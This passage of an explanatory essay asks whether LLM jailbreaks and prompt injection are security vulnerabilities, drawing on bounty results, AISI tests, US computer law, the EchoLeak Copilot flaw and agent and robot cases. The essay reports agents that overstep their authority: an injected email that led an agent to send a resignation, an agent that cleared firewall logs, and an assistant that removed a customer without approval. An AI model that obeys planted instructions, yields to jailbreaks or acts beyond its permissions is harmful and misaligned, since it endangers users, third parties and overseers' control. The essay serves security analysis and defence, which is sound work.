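The final version is clearly much cheaper. Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in security is harder to judge from these counts. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours. At the 2025 design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, and chance could explain a gap that small.

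The company also says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. But the version of the 2025 design that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison already refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new architecture.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs. Experts outside the programme did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty result therefore reflects who took part and how long they spent, and a determined specialist may still find a universal jailbreak when the participants found none.

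Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, which it normally answers with 74.2% accuracy. When they wrapped the questions in two of the jailbreaks that evade the older classifiers, accuracy dropped to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

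### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, an outside body, has measured the same thing across several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would unlock help with biological misuse. They found one for the earlier system in ten minutes, using an already public technique. The later system required a new technique and more than seven hours, about forty times as much expert effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

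It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. An attacker with enough skill can sometimes avoid the loss of quality that Cunningham and colleagues saw.

The forty-fold increase is a best case, because biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Protection varies partly because companies build extra classifiers only for certain subjects, and partly because it is harder to block subjects with many legitimate uses, such as computer security, without annoying honest users.

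More capable models were hardly any more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defences. This fits the results for GPT-5-Mini, where retraining cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

In the spring of 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six hours for cybersecurity in 2026 and the seven for biology in 2025 are both less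 than a specialist's working day, though they are not directly comparable because the models, subjects and defences differ.

Defences generally do worse against testers who adapt to them than against a fixed list of known jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute has developed an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

### Compared with patching software

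A programmer can fix the shop website that runs visitors' text as database commands by rewriting the faulty line so that the database always treats this text as data. The attack then fails on that page whatever an outsider types, and honest customers notice no difference.

Sharma and colleagues discovered an ordinary flaw of this kind during their bounty programme. The classifier correctly flagged a harmful answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through before the system stopped, so one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. A programmer can completely remove an error like that.

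Nobody can correct a classifier's judgement in the same way. Developers can add examples of a new technique, and many variations of it, to the training data, and the retrained classifier may then block a whole class of similar prompts. Anthropic built a new classifier this way after a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model was reported in 2026. But the classifier still only estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks one. A lower threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more honest requests. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic was near the strict end of this trade-off. Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them, and chemists would probably meet more of these refusals than most people.

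Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error at once, as the 2026 system seems to have done, but the fix is still statistical. It is a separate question whether a weakness can still count as a vulnerability if no patch fully removes it.

Finding a new jailbreak may take days, but using a published one can take minutes, as the institute's ten-minute test showed. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects a product only until the jailbreak spreads, so how quickly the developer responds matters as much as how strong the original defence was.

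A company can also detect attackers while they are still searching for a jailbreak. Testers of Anthropic's final version made around 198,000 attempts for one high-risk success. A company that watches for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers has a good chance of noticing a search that large. It can then investigate the user, close the account, or retrain the classifier before the attacker succeeds.

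All these responses depend on the company running the model on its own computers, where one update protects every user. When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it cannot patch the copies people already have.

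## Does a jailbreak break into anything?

Companies defend against jailbreaks with some of the same tools they use against hackers, such as monitoring, bounties and account bans, but this doesn't make a jailbreak a hack. Four arguments support the view that a jailbreak is ordinary model behaviour, and each has a serious reply.

### The user stays inside their own account

A jailbreaker signs in with their own account and types into the box that the company provides. The jailbreak gives them no new access, so they still can't read other customers' conversations, alter the model's weights or run programs on the company's servers. Unlike a burglar, they haven't entered anywhere they had no right to be, and they are reading the model's answer in the same chat. On this argument, the user has broken the service's terms of use, which the company can enforce by closing the account. Several large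 developers draw a similar line when deciding which reports their security programmes accept.

The reply is that a rule about use can also be a security rule, and that the people it protects may be outside the system. Many colour photocopiers, for example, will not copy banknotes. The user may own the copier, and copying a note exposes no secret and alters no record, but the check exists because counterfeiting harms people who have never used the machine. Similarly, a developer that blocks help with nerve agents has decided what its system must prevent and whom it should protect.

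*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is one of the strongest statements of the view that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS. They call thorough testing of safeguards "a critical matter of public safety". They want developers to handle jailbreaks the way the software industry handles its own flaws, which are reported privately, kept secret for a limited time while the company prepares a fix, and then published. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and would benefit from such a system, but their point that the public is at risk does not depend on that.

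Still, the reply does not make every usage rule a security rule. A developer may also forbid its chatbot to swear or to discuss a rival's products. A rule can reasonably be counted as a security rule if it exists to stop an adversary from harming somebody and the operator enforces it with something built to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. The rule about nerve agents meets both conditions, while the rule about rival products fails the first, no matter how cleverly a user evades it.

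### The model did what its input asked

During a jailbreak, a language model predicts the next token exactly as it does for any other prompt. Nothing crashes, and no line of code is at fault. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a jailbroken model is following the instructions in its prompt. If the developers dislike the answer, they either trained the model badly or wanted two incompatible things from it.

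But computers also follow their input during most conventional attacks. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious prompts with memory corruption, in which an attacker uses a bug to overwrite values in a computer's memory. In the paper's example, a program written in C sets aside space for 100 numbers and then writes a 101st, which overwrites a neighbouring variable and changes it from 5 to 7. The processor has carried out every instruction correctly. An attacker who can choose what to write, and where, may gain control of the whole machine. According to the paper, memory-safety errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, and people treat them as vulnerabilities even though the processor followed its instructions.

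In such cases, people judge the flaw by what the product was meant to do. Safeguards are part of a commercial chatbot, which its developer sells as a system that declines certain requests. A prompt that defeats the safeguards makes the chatbot do what the developer designed it not to do.

The comparison with memory corruption has limits. A successful memory attack often lets the attacker run any program on someone else's computer, while a jailbreak usually ends with an answer on the attacker's own screen. Identifying a jailbreak can also require judgement. A program either wrote past the end of its allotted space or it didn't, but two careful chemists could disagree about whether a model should have answered a particular chemistry question. In borderline cases, it may therefore be unclear whether a jailbreak has happened.

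Williams-King and colleagues also liken the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that defenders have had no days to prepare for because they have never seen them. They argue that defenders cannot keep up when new attacks are far easier to produce than new defences, as was the case with language models. They report that one short phrase got past the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that attacks are no longer so easy to produce for the most heavily defended subjects. The comparison still holds, because software companies also harden their products in the hope of making attacks harder.

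### It is only text, and people can find it elsewhere

A jailbroken chatbot produces words that hurt nobody to read, and much of what a model refuses to say is already in libraries. Tim Van hamme, a security researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, defends a version of this argument in *Jailbreaking*. He writes that "Companies do not care about jailbreaking" and that he cannot entirely disagree. He thinks a jailbreak yields little that a person could not get from a search engine, a textbook or an online community.

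He adds that serious attackers have easier options. They can download a capable open model whose refusals someone has already removed, or use a company's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away. Either method only has to be done once, whereas a jailbreak prompt may fail after the next update. If this is right, jailbreaks bypass a safeguard that serious attackers can already avoid.

The usual answer is that all of this affects how serious a jailbreak is but doesn't settle whether it is a vulnerability. Suppose a flaw in the shop's website exposes customer records that thieves had already published after an earlier theft. The flaw may do little further harm, and the shop's engineers might give it a low priority, but they would still call it a vulnerability. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak could be a vulnerability of very low severity.

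One standard definition makes this answer less certain. CERT/CC describes a vulnerability as letting an attacker do things that "wouldn't otherwise be available to them". The phrase makes more sense if it refers to what the product would otherwise allow, rather than to what is available from any source. If it meant any source, a jailbreak that reveals only what a search would reveal would not be a vulnerability, but neither would the flaw that exposed the already stolen records, and few security teams would accept that.

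The claim that the output is only text still holds for a chat window, but not for a model whose output can trigger actions through tools. Van hamme himself calls the modest impact of jailbreaking temporary and expects the risk to grow as companies let models write software, make payments and handle people's email.

### The model cannot see the context

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 Normal Tech essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that whether a request is dangerous often depends on facts that the prompt leaves out. A phishing email, for instance, may be a note about an urgent project deadline with a link to click. The text is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

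Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of misuse that looks like ordinary use. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory technique, as thousands of biologists do. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building "a computer that can’t be used for bad things". A supporter of the instruction-following view can go further and argue that if a model can't recognise misuse even when its safeguards work perfectly, refusals do not mark the boundary between safe and dangerous use, so someone who gets past them has not crossed it.

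But defenders can supply the missing context outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. An email scanner can inspect the link. A company can review an account that has sent hundreds of requests, which together reveal much more about the user's purpose than any single message. An assessment then has to cover the whole deployed system, including monitoring and account controls.

The essay also gives the instruction-following view less support than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and say that their concern is misuse that requires no bypass. For example, a scammer can misuse the product by simply asking for a persuasive email and getting one. No safeguard failed there, so there is nothing to classify as a vulnerability, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets something the developer chose to block.

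A developer can also choose a rule that the model can enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without a person's consent as an exception to their argument, then withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model can't determine who has consented. A model can refuse to produce any nude images without that information, and they added that this is still a worthwhile trade-off and one that many developers make. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, sensibly concludes that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it.

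### Spam filters, copy protection and clerks

People on both sides argue by analogy, often comparing a language model's safeguards to a spam or virus filter. Both kinds of safeguard sort inputs by how suspicious they look and have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. An adversary rewords the message until it gets through, and the developer updates the filter. The comparison fits less well on who needs protection, because a spam filter shields the recipient of a message from the stranger who sent it. The person who jailbreaks a model wants the output and is also its recipient.

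A way of evading a spam filter can be recorded as a security vulnerability, although the spam comparison is usually meant to show that evasion is routine and not a security flaw. One spam message that slips through is simply a miss. But the public CVE catalogue has a 2019 entry for Proofpoint's email filter, which revealed its scores in message headers. Researchers used the scores to build a copy of the filter and learn which words would get a message past it, and the entry covers this repeatable method. By analogy, a universal jailbreak would be a better candidate for a vulnerability than a single odd answer from a chatbot, which would be a miss.

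Copy protection is closer to a jailbreak in one respect. Customers may use the film or game they bought, but a digital lock limits what they can do with it. Removing the lock defeats a control that protects a third party, the copyright holder, without stealing data or entering anyone else's computer. But the customer has the disc, while the chatbot runs on the company's computers. A jailbreak can also do worse harm, since weapons advice could lead to deaths, while the copyright holder stands to lose money.

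US copyright law, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), treats getting round a technical protection as an offence in its own right, but it matters whether the measure is a lock or only a notice. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its protections by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to avoid. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes it as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. If the same distinction applied to chatbots, a classifier that cuts off an answer would look more like a lock, while a line in the system prompt asking the model to avoid a subject would look more like a notice, though the user never sees it.

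The third comparison is with a clerk who has the authority to issue permits and gives one to a customer who lacks the right papers but tells a moving story. Security people call such manipulation social engineering, and many companies train their staff to resist it. Many jailbreaks work in a similar way, in that a user who can't produce the forbidden answer manipulates a model that can. The comparison also shows that a weakness can be a security problem even if nobody would list it in a catalogue of software flaws.

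Jailbreaks are worse than tricks played on a clerk. A clerk may become suspicious after the tenth attempt or call a supervisor. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others too, at any hour, and people can share it online. A string of meaningless characters can also jailbreak a model, though no clerk would hand over a permit because of one. The clerk comparison explains persuasion well, but a jailbreak is more like a software exploit in that people can repeat it at scale.

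### Is it a failure of alignment?

Some researchers classify jailbreaks as evidence that alignment has failed, meaning that developers have not got the model to pursue the aims they intend. They start from a very simple rule, that a model should not help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. Human writing is full of examples of this rule, and developers have spent years training models to follow it. Yet a model that refuses a request in English may comply when the same request is in a less common language or inside a data file. A person who understood the rule would apply it however the request was presented.

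On this reading, the model has learned something narrower that matches the rule on its training examples. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. They care about it because some optimists expect capable models to absorb human values from text almost automatically. If models absorbed any values this way, they should have absorbed a rule this common and heavily trained.

The main objection is that a jailbroken model is playing another character. A language model can write in the voice of almost anyone, and developers train it to favour one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Many jailbreaks get it to write as a different character, which may leave the assistant's values intact. Alignment would then be a property of characters, and it would make little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned.

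That objection may be right about what happens inside the model, but a crime victim suffers the same harm whichever character gave the advice. Developers are also trying to keep the assistant character in place under pressure. And some jailbreaks involve no change of character. A user may tell a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do, and a model that believes the story has misjudged the facts rather than shown bad values. That explanation works less well if the model still registers the request as harmful while complying with it, as some of the experiments on models' internal numbers suggest happens.

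The alignment reading and the vulnerability view can both be correct, because the first is about the cause of a jailbreak and the second is about its effect. But they differ on what counts as a fix. A good classifier can stop a forbidden answer from reaching the user without changing the model. A security team might then consider the jailbreak fixed, while an alignment researcher would still see a problem because the model still generated the answer.

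### What US computer law counts as a break-in

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One of its central provisions covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. Courts apply it to almost any computer on the internet. For jailbreaks, the hard part is deciding when someone with a valid account has exceeded their authorized access.

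The Supreme Court addressed that question in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had used his valid access to a police database to look up information for money, and the Court held that this did not violate the act. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a user who may enter part of a system does not commit the offence by using that access for a bad purpose, but does commit it by obtaining information from areas that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases.

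Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), applied this to language models. They use "direct prompt injection" for most of what other writers call jailbreaks. Someone who has no right to use the model at all is clearly liable, they say. For someone with an ordinary account, the answer depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model, and *Van Buren* supports two readings:

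- Some passages suggest that a person must *enter* another part of the system. A jailbreaker only types into a box they may already use. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who speaks through a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret. Such deception rarely leads to liability under the CFAA.
- Other passages require only that a person *obtain* information from somewhere off limits. If a safety filter can make information off limits, then getting past the filter may be enough.

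They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but far from certain. Good intentions would not help the user, because the act requires only that the access be intentional. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security researchers, but it can change that policy, which does not bind companies that want to sue.

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, is more confident that jailbreaking can be a crime. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he argues that a content restriction is a gate made of code, and that a user who knowingly bypasses it has gone beyond what the developer authorised. He mainly compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, which Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers illegal. He also argues that newly generated text counts as information obtained from a computer, just as a stored record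 does.

Kilovaty describes the restrictions as hard-coded, which suits a classifier that stops an answer. It suits refusal training less well, because that only gives the model a learned tendency to refuse. The comparison with SQL injection is also strained, since an injection on the shop's website exposes other customers' stored orders, whereas a jailbreak produces new text from a model the user is allowed to query. Kilovaty raises Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and admits that it is hard to apply to AI. A safeguard that an expert beats in ten minutes could count as a speed bump, and one that takes seven hours as a real barrier. Kilovaty's longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes prosecuting only serious cases.

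Other parts of the CFAA cover damage, which the act defines as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. When a union flooded a company with so many calls and emails that its staff could not use their own lines, an appeals court held that this could count as damage. Courts have generally held that merely disclosing information is not damage, as Albert and colleagues explain. A jailbreak that changes nothing for other users would therefore be hard to prosecute as damage. A company that sues must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. *Van Buren* indicates that these losses must come from technological harm, so bad publicity over a screenshot of a jailbreak would probably not qualify.

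Free speech may limit the CFAA further. Most jailbreaks are in plain English, and Albert and colleagues doubt that courts would let a law against harmful computer commands cover so much ordinary language. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to use the act to stop students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free. The judge favoured a narrower and more technical reading of the act, but the case settled without a full opinion. But a court could decide that a prompt works like code and deserves less protection than speech.

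The latest important ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerned an AI shopping assistant, not a jailbreak. In August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon's website. The assistant looked at screenshots and sent navigation instructions to the customer's browser, which then communicated with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court defined access as "entering a computer system itself" and held that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's system.

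A jailbreaker plainly accesses the developer's computers, so the ruling does not decide whether they exceed their authorisation. But the court's idea of what counts as entering a system is close to the narrower reading of *Van Buren*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) places the ruling in a series of decisions that confine the CFAA to real intrusions. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service through contract law, the remedy that would fit a jailbreak under the instruction-following view.

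Companies have nonetheless called prompting an attack when it helped their legal case. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI said in a court filing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, sued a competitor, Pathway, over dozens of prompts that it said were meant to extract the instructions behind its product. OpenEvidence (2025) called them cyberattacks in its complaint. Pathway (2025) replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, after another company it was suing had bought Pathway, and settled a similar case against a third competitor soon afterwards. In neither case did a court rule on whether the prompts were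 a break-in. Both cases also concerned the company's own secrets, so they involve confidentiality in a way that cases A and B do not.

Microsoft had a stronger claim when it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered the capabilities of AI services and resold access, with instructions for producing sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. Microsoft sued under both the CFAA and the DMCA and complained specifically of tools for bypassing guardrails. But CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the defendants allegedly got in with stolen credentials, which would be a conventional break-in even if the AI had no safeguards.

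The law fits prompt injection no better. Security people would readily call the planted email in case C an attack, but the person who accessed the computer was an innocent employee who did not intend one. Albert and colleagues think this makes the attacker's liability less certain, and Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that gaps in cybercrime law leave such attacks uncovered. Because the legal definition doesn't clearly cover case C, it is a poor guide to whether A and B are security failures.

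Congress could avoid this question by basing liability on misuse, which would not require proof that anyone had broken into anything. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Cases A and B under the definitions

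The standard definitions of a vulnerability sort case A (a page of slurs in the user's own chat) and case B (expert help with a serious crime) as follows:

| A vulnerability is a weakness that could… | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (NISTIR 7435) | No | No |
| let someone violate the system's security policy (RFC 4949) | Only if the ban on slurs is a security rule | Yes, if the ban on such help is a security rule, as it usually is |
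| let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy and do what they otherwise couldn't (CERT/CC) | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes, if "otherwise" refers to this product |
| let someone produce an adverse effect (one of NIST's broader entries) | Yes, though the effect may be slight | Yes |

The jailbreak prompt leaves the model's weights and everyone else's conversations unchanged, so it is hard to argue that either case meets the first definition by harming the model's integrity. If a temporary change in one user's answers counted as a loss of integrity, any prompt that got an unwanted answer would also harm integrity, and the term would lose most of its use. Case B might involve malware that harms the integrity of somebody else's computer, but that computer would have its own vulnerability.

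Case A is therefore usually a content failure rather than a security vulnerability. The ban on slurs mainly keeps the product decent and protects the company from bad press, and only the person who asked for the text sees it. The answer could change if the same trick made a chatbot post slurs from other people's accounts, because that would harm people who had not asked for them.

Case B is a vulnerability under any policy-based definition, even though the user breaks into nothing. The developer forbids such help to protect people from an adversary, and builds safeguards to withstand that adversary's attempts. Requiring harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability makes sense when the worst outcome is damage to the system or its data. In case B, the people in danger are outside the system, so that requirement leaves out the harm the safeguards exist to prevent.

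The two cases can also come from the same weakness. Someone may discover a universal jailbreak while trying to get a chatbot to swear, and the prompt may work just as well for questions about weapons. So a screenshot of slurs is weak evidence of how serious the problem is, and whoever receives the report has to find out what else the prompt can make the model do.

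## Can a built-in weakness still be a vulnerability?

Supporters of the instruction-following view often argue that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities because they are inherent to language models. A model processes rules, requests and documents as a single stream of tokens, and no training or filter is certain to catch every bad prompt. Supporters conclude that it makes no sense to report a jailbreak as a flaw.

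Prompt injection suggests that a built-in weakness can still be a vulnerability. It arises partly from the same cause as jailbreaks. A model that reads a stranger's email cannot reliably tell the text it should summarise from instructions it should follow. Yet companies and security agencies treat prompt injection as a vulnerability when it leaks data or triggers actions.

### The Copilot flaw of 2025

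Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could extract confidential material from Copilot by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company, and the employee only had to use Copilot normally. The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot but read like routine business correspondence, so it got past the classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed its instructions. It put the confidential details into a web address, which the employee's software contacted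 automatically. The employee saw no sign that an outside email had shaped the answer.

Anything the employee could read through Copilot was at risk. Over 10,000 businesses were using the product by mid-2024. Researchers demonstrated the attack. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

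Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The record, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes it as "AI command injection" and lists it under the general category for injection flaws. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it 7.5 (high). Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft also counted a slight loss of integrity and effects beyond the flawed component.

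The fix dealt with the route the data took. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Neither change helps the model distinguish instructions from other text in an email. A differently worded email might still get the model to follow an attacker's instructions, and would leak data if the attacker also found another way to get it out.

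A defender of the instruction-following view could argue that the CVE number applies to faults in the software around the model. Two of the three defences that failed were ordinary web controls, one on links and one on which sites the software could contact. If either had held, Copilot could have followed the attacker's instructions without leaking anything automatically. But the attack also depended on the model following instructions in a stranger's email, and Microsoft's description of the flaw names this part.

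A CVE entry also doesn't have to require action from customers. Microsoft had already fixed a later command-injection flaw in Copilot when it published *CVE-2026-42824*, and it says the entry exists for transparency.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests to developers that the same kind of fix will work. Databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart. Language models have no such built-in distinction, and training them to prioritise instructions or marking outside text as data only adds one on top. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

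David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its operator has to make attacks less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

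David C's most important recommendation is to have ordinary software restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. He also advises operators to log the model's tool use so that they can spot failed attacks. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

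The same post calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability and says it cannot be fully removed. These claims are compatible because whether a weakness is a vulnerability depends on what an adversary can do with it. Its being built in affects how to respond. David C also thinks accepting the weakness as permanent makes action more urgent. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

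However, the NCSC's reasoning only partly supports the view that jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. A confused deputy has more authority than the person manipulating it, but a jailbreak in a chat window usually gives the user no new authority over anyone's data or accounts. The NCSC's main remedy, restricting what the system can do, doesn't help there either. An operator can stop an assistant from sending email, but a chatbot that can't write text is useless. Prompt injection therefore shows that a built-in weakness can be a vulnerability, but not that every jailbreak is one.

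### Older weaknesses that remain

Security teams have dealt with permanent weaknesses for decades. Memory corruption in C programs is one of them, and Williams-King and colleagues say no defence against it has withstood continued scrutiny from attackers. Average professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA reduces this to 0.01 per 1,000 lines in one critical 400,000-line application, at a cost of about $30 million a year. The lasting solutions are to prove mathematically that a program is correct or to write it in a safer language, such as Rust, which checks for memory errors before the program runs.

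People still treat a particular memory error as a vulnerability, and they report and fix each one in each product even though the language's weakness remains. Developers could likewise accept that models will always be open to manipulation and still record and fix a specific universal jailbreak against a specific product.

The comparison is weaker for repairs, because an engineer can remove a memory error completely but can only make a jailbreak less likely to work. Developers also have no equivalent of Rust to switch to. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be open to a plain jailbreak, because the text comes from a user who is entitled to give instructions.

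A design can be a security weakness even when every component works as specified, as in internet routing. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a dishonest operator can announce false routes and divert other people's traffic. Williams-King and colleagues say that redesigning the system would now be very expensive, so security specialists favour adding cryptographic checks instead.

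Phishing exploits a permanent weakness in people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams in its discussion of Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The company expects that neither problem will probably ever be fully solved. Security teams record phishing attacks, filter messages, train staff and limit what one deceived employee can do, but they don't assign a CVE number to people's tendency to be deceived.

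The Decoder objects that the comparison with phishing shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agent. This is a fair point about who has to act, although OpenAI does train the agent to resist attacks. It built an automated attacker that tests an injection on a simulated agent, studies the result and tries again. In one case, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then used the attacks it found to train a more resistant version. Jailbreaks also differ from phishing because the product's own user does the deceiving, so teaching users to be careful would not help.

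Virus detection is the closest precedent for the classifiers that guard chatbots. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either result would be wrong. Antivirus companies still investigate the viruses their products miss. However, a missed virus is easier to confirm than a harmful answer. An analyst can run a suspicious file on an isolated computer and watch whether it spreads, but the harm from a chatbot's answer often depends on what the reader does next.

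### One jailbreak in three settings

Microsoft advises against giving jailbreaks their own severity, because an incident's severity depends on its consequences. Suppose an employee discovers a false story that gets a model to treat forbidden requests as authorised, and can use the same story in three different products.

In the first, the employee asks in a chat window how to get a fake invoice paid, and the model explains. Nobody has lost money, and the employee still has to forge the invoice and deceive the accounts department. As in case B, other people are at risk only from what the employee does with the answer.

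The company then connects the model to its payment system so it can approve invoices. The employee tells the same story, and this time the agent approves the payment. The company's money is at risk once the surrounding software carries out the model's output using rights the employee doesn't have.

Security agencies from five countries describe similar scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one, a company gives an agent broad access to its devices so it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and, in passing, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group authorized to order this. In another, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent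 took the actions. The agencies name both jailbreaks and prompt injection as ways to make agents do things they shouldn't.

Much of the fault in these scenarios lies with the permissions. If the payment system verified who was making the request, the employee's story could still persuade the model, but no money would move. In this respect the agent is easier to protect than the chat window, even though more is at stake, because the company can put a reliable check between the model's decision and its effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk tasks.

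An agent limited to its user's own rights can still harm other people. In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it, according to Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). No jailbreak was involved, but a malicious user could try to exploit the same access.

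In the third setting, the model plans the movements of a warehouse robot, and the employee uses the story to get it to send the robot through an area where people are working. They are at risk as soon as the robot moves, and an injury may be permanent. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested jailbreaks on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). The systems refused harmful commands when asked directly, but jailbreaks often had a 100% success rate. The two physical robots relied on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old models.

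A jailbreak that works in a chat window may not work unchanged on a robot. Robey and colleagues found that an automated method designed for chatbots tended to produce tutorials, or commands that the robot couldn't carry out. They had to add a step that checked whether the robot could run the resulting code.

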